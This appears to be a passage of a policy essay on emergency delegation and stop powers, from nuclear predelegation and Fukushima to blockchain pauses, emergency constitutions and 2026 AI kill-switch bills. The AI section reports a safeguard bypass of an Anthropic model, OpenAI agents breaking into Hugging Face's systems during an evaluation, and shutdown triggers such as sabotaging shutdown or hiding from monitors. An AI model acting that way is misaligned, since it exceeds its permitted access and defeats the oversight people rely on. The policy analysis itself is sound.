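Eisenhower doubted that anyone could describe the triggers well enough. In December 1958 he asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, a commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. The minutes, *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, also from the Office of the Historian, refer to an "infinite variety of conditions". Donald Quarles of the Defense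 Department answered that the paper only set out principles, and that each commander would get separate instructions for the president to approve. Those instructions would make the rules more detailed, but they still could not cover every case.

Some of the wording would have led even an obedient commander into error. In 1958 James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, pointed out in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that a draft defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat, but then gave as an example a single submarine trying to slip into a major port. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft belonged to the Soviet or Chinese side. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

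A similar problem lasted for years. Feaver and Geers report that by 1968 the plans provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. That October, Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against either country alone. Until the plans changed, a commander who followed them exactly might have destroyed a country that had not attacked.

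Commanders also had to work out from far away whether the United States had been hit. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, from the same office, required the Atlantic commander to prepare every possible means of contact in advance. He could assume that an attack had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. The government still withholds much of this document, so there may have been other conditions. Relying on silence as evidence of an attack is dangerous, because broken equipment or bad weather can also cause it. Trying many channels helps only if the same fault is unlikely to disable all of them. As a precaution, the commander had to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Sending bombers therefore left some time to reverse the decision, which launching a missile did not.

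Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the weapons on their territory or even expel American forces. Burr reports Eisenhower's answer that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

The delegation was kept secret from allies and the public. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater talked about predelegation during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that it existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement, but Johnson did not correct the record, according to the National Security Archive. Voters therefore could not judge an arrangement that might have started a nuclear war. A secret delegation also does little to discourage an enemy from trying to kill the president, because the enemy may not know that somebody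 else can retaliate. But Feaver and Geers note that an enemy who knows the details can look for ways to defeat the system.

#### Trust in the commanders

Eisenhower wanted his commanders to be "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions, and he asked the Defense Department to brief them in person. He had reason to ask, because in 1957 General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command had told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The instructions Eisenhower approved two years later allowed a commander to attack Soviet territory only if the United States was itself under attack.

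No lock could have stopped such a commander, because predelegation has to work when the commander can reach nobody else to supply a code. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this authority must hold everything needed to give a valid launch order and can therefore make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone below, which leaves the commander's integrity as the safeguard.

None of the commanders abused that trust, but their record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If seven held the authority from late 1959 until 1976, they served about 119 commander-years without an unauthorised launch. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a risk of up to 2.5% per commander per year, which would be unacceptable. Even at 0.1% per commander per year, the chance of at least one unauthorised launch over the period would have been 11%.

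Feaver and Geers call predelegation "essentially free" compared with building communications that could survive every possible attack. It costs little money, but it exposes the country to the risk of error or misuse every year, whether or not an attack comes. Whether it is worth that risk depends on how likely an attack is to cut off the president, and on whether something else could reduce that danger. Later, the faster forces that Knight-Boyle described partly reduced it. The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the commanders' launch powers. Nobody outside the government knows whether any remain.

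### Masao Yoshida at Fukushima

Someone can have the ability to act without the authority. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, applies this distinction to nuclear weapons and argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use them at some point, so the question is when. In March 2011, Masao Yoshida, the manager of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, had control of the pumps, but it was much less clear whether he had the authority to keep them running.

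#### An order without a delegate

On 11 March a tsunami knocked out the plant's power, and the reactors began to lose their cooling. At 17:12 Yoshida told his staff to look into pumping water into Units 1 and 2 with fire engines. Nobody seriously pursued this until about two the next morning, according to the Japanese government inquiry's report, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*.

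Yoshida had the authority to order fire engines to pump water into Unit 1, and he gave the order early, but the plant's emergency plan did not say who would carry it out. Each of the emergency centre's twelve teams could reasonably think the job belonged to another. The firefighters were there to put out fires and rescue people, the operations team was responsible for pipes indoors but not outdoors, and the recovery team's role was to repair broken equipment, not to run working fire engines. Steady pumping began at 05:46, more than 14 hours after Unit 1's cooling had failed.

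Another cause of the delay, according to the inquiry, was that managers believed for hours that a backup cooling system at Unit 1 was still working, so they thought Unit 2 was in more danger. Even if the job had been perfectly assigned, the team might have gone to the wrong reactor first. The inquiry thought earlier pumping might have slowed the damage to the core, but warned against hastily concluding that it could have prevented the damage.

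#### The order to stop

Fresh water was running short by noon on 12 March. Yoshida ordered preparations to use seawater, and the president of TEPCO, the plant's owner, approved. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* explains that salt water can ruin a reactor for good. An explosion at 15:36 wrecked the hoses just before they were ready, and seawater did not start to flow until 19:04.

At 19:25 TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office called to say that the office had not yet approved injecting seawater. Headquarters and the plant conferred by video and decided to suspend the pumping. The executives thought they could not continue without the prime minister's approval, and the liaison expected only a short pause, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. Yet they had heard an hour before the pumping began that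 the industry minister had ordered seawater injection under the law.

The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported that Yoshida first told his workers to disregard the order he was about to give, then gave it for his superiors' benefit, and the water kept flowing.

Under the formal rules, Yoshida was probably disobeying, though his superiors were themselves guessing at what the prime minister wanted. Asahi Shimbun's *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt* reports that the head of a plant could decide what to do in an ordinary accident, but needed the company president's approval to pump seawater into a reactor core. The president had given that approval, then took part in the video conference where it was decided to stop.

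Yoshida's judgement was sound given what he knew. Seawater had been entering the system for 21 minutes, so stopping would probably have saved little of the reactor's value, and a core without water gets hotter. A TEPCO vice president later called the decision technically appropriate. Asahi Shimbun wrote that Yoshida turned out to be right, but how much his decision helped depends on how much of the water reached the core.

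Yoshida reported his decision badly. He let his company believe for more than two months that the pumping had stopped. On 21 May TEPCO and the government wrongly reported that it had stopped and then resumed at 20:20 on the prime minister's instruction. Yoshida corrected this only when TEPCO questioned him on 24 and 25 May, with international inspectors already in Japan. TEPCO considered disciplining him for his silence, and a nuclear engineer told Asahi Shimbun that people would naturally suspect the other records too. His silence was also dangerous on the night itself. If headquarters had learned that the seawater was harmful, the executives would have had no reason to repeat the order to stop, because they thought he had obeyed it.

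Eisenhower's kind of delegation would not have helped Yoshida, because it ended as soon as the commander could speak to the president, and Yoshida was in contact with his superiors the whole time. He needed authority that continued even while he was talking to headquarters, because he understood the reactor better than his superiors did. A plant could let its manager continue a safety measure already under way unless headquarters gives a technical reason to stop, which would also remove the need to lie about it.

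LeMay, too, trusted his own judgement above his instructions, and most people are glad that he never had occasion to act on it. An organisation cannot easily write a rule that permits good disobedience and forbids bad disobedience, because delegates think they are right in both cases. But it can give them more freedom where superiors can still reverse the action. Yoshida's workers, for example, could have turned off the pump at any moment.

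### Emergency stops on blockchains

Nuclear attacks and reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to compare different delegations statistically, but thefts from blockchains are much more common. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. The programs that run on it, called protocols, hold and lend large sums by fixed rules. A thief who finds a flaw can empty a protocol quickly, so many protocols have an emergency stop that lets someone pause the program or freeze an account. However, users often chose these systems because nobody was supposed to have such power.

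Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, compare three ways to assign it. A few keyholders can act with their cryptographic keys, a council can act under a limited mandate, or the whole community can vote. For an arrangement *m* and possible attacks *h*, they give the expected cost as

*C*(*m*) + Σ Pr(*h*) × [*T*(*m*) × *D*(*h*) + *B*(*m*)]

*C* is the cost of letting anyone hold the power, which the protocol bears even if no attack comes. Pr(*h*) is the probability of attack *h*, *T* the time needed to contain it and *D* the damage per unit of time. *B* is the disruption the stop causes innocent users. The sum is over all possible attacks.

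Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that drains $2 million an hour from a protocol. The protocol loses $1 million if keyholders stop the attack in 30 minutes, and $2.5 million if a council takes 75 minutes. The keyholders' speed is therefore worth 10% of the difference, or $150,000. If both would cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice when its standing cost is more than $150,000 lower. If the attack drained $20 million an hour, the keyholders' speed would be worth $1.5 million.

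The formula makes the trade-off clear, but two of its terms are hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a single shock that does not grow with time, though users who need their money would surely mind a three-day freeze more than a one-hour one. They base the standing cost partly on the tone of 271 posts in online discussions. The posts were close to neutral on average, which is little help in estimating how much less people would pay to use a protocol with an emergency stop. They accept that designers cannot estimate either cost with much confidence.

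#### How fast the stops were and how often they worked

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and found 601 in which an emergency stop could in theory have helped. Someone used an emergency stop in 130 cases. Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome for 52 of these.

| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
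| Delegated body | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Community vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times are the more convincing result, because gathering a council takes longer than using a key, and holding a vote takes longer still. But they are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out the period before anyone noticed. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 went undetected for six days, and a faster keyholder could not have saved much of the money. Half an hour is also too long for thefts that finish within a single block of transactions. In those cases, a stop can protect only the money that the thief has not yet reached.

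The slow votes mostly recovered money after a faster action had contained the attack, so the last column doesn't show that slow votes work best. When a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, the operators of the network's computers froze $162 million by refusing to process the thief's transactions. Holders of 90.9% of the voting stake then approved a plan to return it. The case counts as a vote with a success of 73%, but the vote could have returned little without the freeze. On another blockchain, Gnosis, a community decision recovered $9.4 million about a month after a freeze.

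The percentages are also averages of scores for each case. The five votes scored 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66. With so few cases, one can change an average a lot. If one complete success among the nine delegated bodies had been a complete failure, their average would have dropped from 54.4% to about 43%. Keyholders may also have faced harder cases, because they are usually the first to respond. Elem and Talmon call the delegated body the "sweet spot" between speed and trust, which may be true, but these success rates only weakly support it.

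Narrow powers did about as well as broad ones. Stops that affected one account or feature averaged 43.5% success, against 40.4% for stops that affected a whole protocol or network, and they were slightly faster. But a narrow stop can leave a thief another way to move the money. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money got away because the thief could use a different address to approve transfers from a frozen account.

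#### A power that expired too soon

That theft was part of an attack on Balancer, a protocol for trading digital currencies, and it shows what can go wrong when a delegation expires. Balancer's designers had let its team pause certain pools of money, but only for a fixed period, after which nobody could interfere with them. That period had ended for the older pools by the time of the attack, so the team could not pause them and the thief succeeded. The newer pools could still be paused, and doing so contained the loss.

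The designers had good reason to limit how long the power to pause lasted, since a permanent power could be abused at any time. Their mistake was to make it expire on a set date, because the passage of time did not make the program safer. Elem and Talmon recommend that such a power expire only when the program has passed specific security checks, such as a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. They also want councils to seek a new mandate at regular intervals, so that they do not keep their powers merely because nobody has acted to remove them.

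These two recommendations can conflict. If a community forgets to renew a mandate or votes it down in a quiet year, the council may lose its power while the flaw is still there. If the power lasts until the program passes every check, a council that wants to keep it may be slow to finish the checks. After the same attack, the StakeWise protocol's emergency group, in which the company's own team had one of seven votes, recovered $20.7 million by cancelling the thief's tokens and issuing new ones to the community. The company's team then started a vote on a third option, giving up the power altogether, which would make users safer from the group but leave them less protected against another theft.

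## Legal emergency powers and how they end

A blockchain community that gives a few people an emergency stop has to decide how to take that power back. States have faced this problem for much longer. A constitution or law that allows extraordinary powers has to settle who declares the emergency, who confirms it, what the holder of the power may do, when the power lapses and who reviews its use.

Most emergency laws let somebody act first and justify it later, because checking beforehand would delay the response. This fails if the action is irreversible by the time reviewers examine it, or if they cannot reject it.

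### Rome's dictators and Germany's Article 48

In the Roman Republic, the Senate normally advised that a dictator was needed, and one of the two consuls then named somebody else to the post, so the official who declared the emergency did not receive the power. Each dictator had a particular task and had to step down when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. According to tradition, the Romans called Cincinnatus from his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, and he resigned on the sixteenth day.

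Nobody had to vote to end a Roman dictatorship, because it expired after six months. That was long enough for a season of fighting. But the limit worked only while dictators respected it. The Romans stopped using the office for military emergencies after the third century BC. Sulla, backed by an army, revived it in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The early successes are also hard to verify, because the historians who praised Cincinnatus wrote centuries after his time.

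Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, which Germany adopted in 1919, let the president both decide whether there was an emergency and use the emergency powers. If public security and order were in serious danger, the president could take whatever measures were necessary, call in the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The chancellor or another minister had to countersign, but the president appointed the chancellor. The measures had no expiry date. The Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, could demand their withdrawal, but Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag.

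President Paul von Hindenburg used both articles in July 1930. The Reichstag rejected part of the government's financial programme, so he enacted the programme by emergency decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, he dissolved the Reichstag and issued a revised version of the decree before the new election. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 in that election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees. The day after a fire in the Reichstag building in February 1933, Hindenburg suspended basic rights "until further notice", and they remained suspended until Nazi Germany's defeat.

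An expiry date would not have been enough to save the Weimar Republic. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. The Nazi-controlled Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

Article 48 did help the republic at times. President Friedrich Ebert used it in the early 1920s against uprisings from the left and the right, and the republic survived them. By the summer of 1932, Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag, so parliament could hardly have governed in the president's place. Better drafting of the article might have delayed the collapse, but a parliament is a poor check on emergency powers when most of its members want to end the constitution.

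### Deference or ever larger majorities

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. Like Hamilton, they argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the executive has better information and can act faster and more secretly. They expect judges who know less than the government about a threat to correct some of its mistakes but add others of their own. They also doubt that officials are especially prone to panic, or that each crisis leaves the government with more power than the one before. In later work they argue that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than the law does.

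Posner and Vermeule are sceptical of expiry dates too. In a 2009 article cited in *Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026), they pointed to the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law Congress passed after 11 September 2001. Congress put time limits on parts of the law so that it would have to reconsider them, but made most of those parts permanent when the time came.

The need for speed is a good reason for courts and parliaments to defer to the executive in the first hours of an emergency, but a much weaker one three months later, when they have had time to learn the facts and the executive can keep acting while it answers their questions. Elections may also come too late for people who have lost their jobs or their freedom because of a mistaken order.

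Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepts the need for speed at the start but would make emergency powers harder to keep. His proposal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) is for the aftermath of a major terrorist attack, when the government is trying to prevent another. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that, both houses of Congress would have to vote to continue the emergency, with a larger majority required each time. The last column applies this schedule to the Senate elected in November 2026, in which Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

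| Period | Votes needed | Votes a party with 56 senators needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two months | A majority | None |
| Next two months | 60% | 4 |
| Next two months | 70% | 14 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 24 |

A governing party can often win a simple majority on its own but rarely has 80% of the seats, so the schedule forces it to persuade its opponents. Ackerman also wants opposition members to hold the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and he wants the government to compensate innocent people it detains.

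Suppose 85% of legislators support the emergency at first and support falls by five points every two months. If a simple majority could renew it, the emergency would last 14 months after the first vote. Under Ackerman's schedule, it would end after six months, when support had fallen to 70% and renewal required 80%.

The votes on the Patriot Act suggest that Ackerman's rising majorities could matter in practice. The House of Representatives passed the Act in October 2001 by 357 to 66, or 84%. In December 2005 it approved the renewal by 251 to 174, or 59%, which would have been too small a majority at every stage of Ackerman's schedule after the first. Some members might have voted differently if they had known that a few votes could block the renewal, and the Act was ordinary legislation, not a declared emergency. Still, Posner and Vermeule's example is stronger evidence against renewal by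 simple majority than against expiry dates in general.

A minority could also end emergency powers while they are still needed. After six months, 21% of the members of either house could stop the measures, or demand unrelated favours for their votes. This risk is reasonable if ordinary law can handle what remains of the threat. It would be harder to justify in an epidemic that lasts two years, unless the legislature had used the first months to pass ordinary laws for the remaining period.

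South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and each later one needs 60%. In March 2020, however, the government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without asking the Assembly. It lasted just over two years. A strict emergency clause does little to constrain a government that can get most of the same powers from a looser law.

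### Courts in a financial panic

Menon, a law student at the University of Virginia, writes about emergencies that move faster than Congress or the courts. In a financial panic, the money banks need to keep operating can disappear within hours, and delaying a rescue by a day or two may bring widespread collapse. By the time a court rules, the regulator has either carried out the rescue or abandoned it.

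American financial regulators have very broad emergency powers. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, can make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, but the law doesn't define those words. In 2008 the Fed used this power to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan and took 79.9% of the company in return, though the law did not clearly permit it to take shares. Regulators later used a similarly vague exception to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the usual $250,000 limit, although the two were only the sixteenth and nineteenth largest banks in the country.

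In an earlier article, Samer Saffarini argued that stricter courts would discourage regulators from declaring emergencies that don't exist (false alarms, in the terms of the threshold rule). The Supreme Court had already moved toward stricter review in 2024, when it ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. Menon agrees that regulators can overreach, but thinks the fear of losing in court may also make them hesitate in a real crisis (a missed alarm). Menon gives no example of a financial regulator that held back for this reason, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

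Menon proposes that Congress write "legible emergency powers", laws that define in advance the facts that trigger a power, what the regulator may do and for how long, and what it must disclose. Regulators could then act quickly because they would know they were within the law, and courts would have definite terms against which to check their actions afterwards. One model is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control how a material is distributed to civilians only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market.

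Menon's other model, the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, is less precise than it looks. It lists hurricanes, earthquakes, droughts and other natural catastrophes that can count as a major disaster, but the president decides whether the damage is "of sufficient severity and magnitude" to warrant federal help. A list also suits hurricanes better than financial crises, which may take a form that nobody thought to include. Eisenhower had the same difficulty with his instructions to commanders. Menon accepts that regulators would lose the power to act when the listed triggers were absent, and suggests that states and large banks prepare their own safeguards in case federal regulators cannot act.

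### Emergency constitutions and deaths in natural disasters

About nine in ten of the world's constitutions have explicit emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether these provisions help governments save lives. They scored constitutions by how much the provisions favour the executive, including who can declare an emergency, whether anyone else must approve it, and which powers follow. They then compared these scores with deaths in natural disasters across countries, adjusting for the severity of each disaster.

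Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries that give the executive more emergency power had more deaths in disasters, a result they called unexpected. If concentrating power saved lives by saving time, those countries should have had fewer. They also found that governments restricted human rights more after disasters in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary democracies or autocracies.

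Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. That would fit the harm to human rights, but it explains the deaths less well, because most people killed by an earthquake die before any government could exploit it. Officials busy securing power might neglect the relief effort, but statistics on deaths and constitutions cannot show whether they did.

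The extra deaths may also have causes unrelated to emergency powers. Suppose a typical earthquake kills 200 people in each of 100 countries with weak public services, and 50 in each of 100 countries with good ones. Emergency powers don't affect the death toll in either group, but 80 of the countries with weak services and 30 of those with good services have given their executives strong powers. The countries with strong powers would then average about 159 deaths, and the rest about 83. Researchers can adjust for differences such as national income, but they can hardly measure everything that matters, such as whether builders follow safety codes or officials take bribes.

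Adjusting for severity is difficult too. An earthquake's magnitude doesn't depend on the government, but the number of people left homeless partly does, so adjusting for damage could hide some of the effect of a good or bad response. A government may also never use the powers its constitution grants, or may take powers the constitution leaves out from ordinary statutes, as South Africa's government did in 2020.

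The study is therefore weak evidence that strong emergency powers cause deaths. It is better evidence against claiming confidently that they save lives, because a large benefit should have shown up in the comparison unless other differences between the countries hid it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two AI models from Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials were again using a law written for another purpose. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

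On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to deal with such cases. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to take any of these steps.

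The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
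- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

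The bill lets the government act quickly, but the company bears the loss if the order is a mistake. A company that petitions at the last moment may wait seven days for an answer from the same official who gave the order. If it earns $500 million a year from the model, it loses nearly $10 million in that time.

#### Whether an order would come in time

An order can come before a disaster even though the incident must be one that "has occurred", because only the incidents defined by deaths or damage require actual harm. If someone notices a model hiding an ability from its monitors, that could trigger an order before the model hurts anyone. The trigger also suits harm that comes in a series, like the terrorist attacks Ackerman had in mind, because the government can act on the first event to prevent the next.

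The bill works badly for a single catastrophe with no earlier incident. If engineers had strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster, but no incident had occurred yet, the secretary could not order a shutdown. In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill refers to a credible risk only in the part about technical measures that companies may have to prepare.

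Reporting would probably take longer than deciding. Companies have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, about two weeks after it began containing the agents. Even if the 15 days had started at the first alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. Hugging Face might have told the department sooner, but it announced the incident only after the intrusion was over.

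In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The dates of the July incident support his view. In a fast emergency, the duty to maintain a working switch may be more useful than the secretary's power, because the company's own staff could use the switch at once. OpenAI's responders, for example, now pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The secretary's order would then matter mainly when a company refused to act or failed to see the danger.

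Thierer also worries that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. The bill would give them some room to do even less, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Under a literal reading, a company whose switch failed during an emergency could escape a penalty by repairing it four weeks later.

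The fines may also be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take more time.

#### Tests and unreleased models

Lieu's office claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion and the episode with Anthropic's models, but the bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

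A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception is sensible, because developers should not fear a shutdown order each time a test reveals bad behaviour. But OpenAI said the July incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", which it could argue was structured testing from beginning to end.

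The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment and entered another company's systems. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might accept either reading. The government would also need to show that the agents met one of the four definitions. Thierer described them as a system that did what its operators had directed, and if he is right, they may not have been pursuing an unintended goal. The intrusion is not known to have caused anywhere near $100 million in damage. A simple fix would be to end the exception as soon as a system affects anyone who has not agreed to take part in the test.

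Unreleased models are another gap. A company comes under the bill if it offers a costly AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. One of the models involved in July was unreleased and had no customers. If "technology" means a particular model, even a popular new model might fall outside the bill until the year after its release, because it earned nothing the year before. A court might instead treat all of a company's models as one technology, and the secretary could clarify the definitions by regulation before an emergency arises.

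The bill fits Anthropic's case no better. Researchers had found that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws. This is not clearly a covered incident, and the model had not sabotaged a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or killed anyone.

#### How an order would end

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order. The secretary has to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and Congress doesn't have to vote. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a company could argue in court that a shutdown had gone on too long, but it would have to sue within 60 days. If the danger passed in the fourth month, the company would depend on the secretary to lift the order.

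A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has much clearer limits. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. The order would take effect as soon as the company receives it, and would have to state what would lead the secretary to lift it. It could apply only to certain users or uses. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would have to lift either sooner if the risk has passed. At an expedited hearing, the secretary would have the burden of justifying the order.

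The earlier trigger has a higher threshold. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might not have met that threshold, although the bill would have covered their internal use. An independent inspector who finds an imminent risk has up to 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, about as long as the whole intrusion lasted.

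The time limits are also weaker than Ackerman's. The secretary can renew a final order by making a new written finding, without anyone else's consent. A provisional order followed by a final order and two renewals would last 315 days. Requiring a new finding for each renewal makes an order less likely to stay in force through neglect, but a secretary determined to keep a model shut down could keep renewing the order until a court intervened.

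### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, The Next Web reported. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows this where "necessary and appropriate". That wording gives the Commission more freedom than the American bills would give a secretary, but it is the kind of vague trigger that Menon criticises.

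| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | European Commission |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Models used only inside the company | Doubtful | Covered | Doubtful |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None |
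| Status in late 2026 | In committee | In revision | In force |

The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it asks for a measure. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process looks more like a product recall than an emergency stop, and a recall does little about a model that has never been on the market. The Next Web reports that it is unclear whether even the duty to report serious incidents applied to OpenAI's July intrusion, because the company says the model behind it was internal. The Commission's AI Office publishes nothing about these powers, so nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used them.

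### What Congress has done since July

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position to try again in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority.

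Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. The two bills may conflict. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that received an order from the homeland security secretary after an incident could argue that the order was really meant to prevent another incident, and that only the commerce secretary could issue an order for that reason.

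The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause the development of advanced AI before any emergency arose. The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had put safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Ending the pause on a condition instead of a date, much as Elem and Talmon recommended for emergency stops on blockchains, avoids lifting it before the safety rules exist. But a president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts in the department empty, and one who opposed it could fill them quickly and approve weak rules.

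## Rules fixed before the emergency

People who write a rule for a future emergency can take months over it, consult experts and hear objections. When the emergency comes, whoever is on duty only has to recognise the trigger and carry out the action. A usable rule also needs a default for when nobody answers and a way to return to normal. A summer camp beside a river might adopt this one:

| Part | The camp's rule |
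|---|---|
| Trigger | The weather service issues a flash flood warning for the county |
| Action | Counsellors walk the campers up to the dining hall on the hill |
| Default | If the office doesn't answer the radio within five minutes, they go anyway |
| Way to resume | They return when the warning has ended and the director has checked the river |

A rule's default matters most when communications fail. Camp Mystic's rule kept campers in their cabins beside the river when no instructions came over the loudspeakers. If the rule had been to leave unless told to stay, and counsellors had had radios, they could have started uphill soon after the flood warning.

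People who write a rule in advance can also set its trigger calmly, using the threshold rule. Suppose the county gets six flash flood warnings a year and the river reaches the cabins once in twenty years. Then 119 of every 120 walks uphill would be needless. The rule is still worth having if a missed flood is more than 119 times as bad as a needless walk in the wet and dark, and parents would surely agree that it is.

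### Drills in hospitals and cockpits

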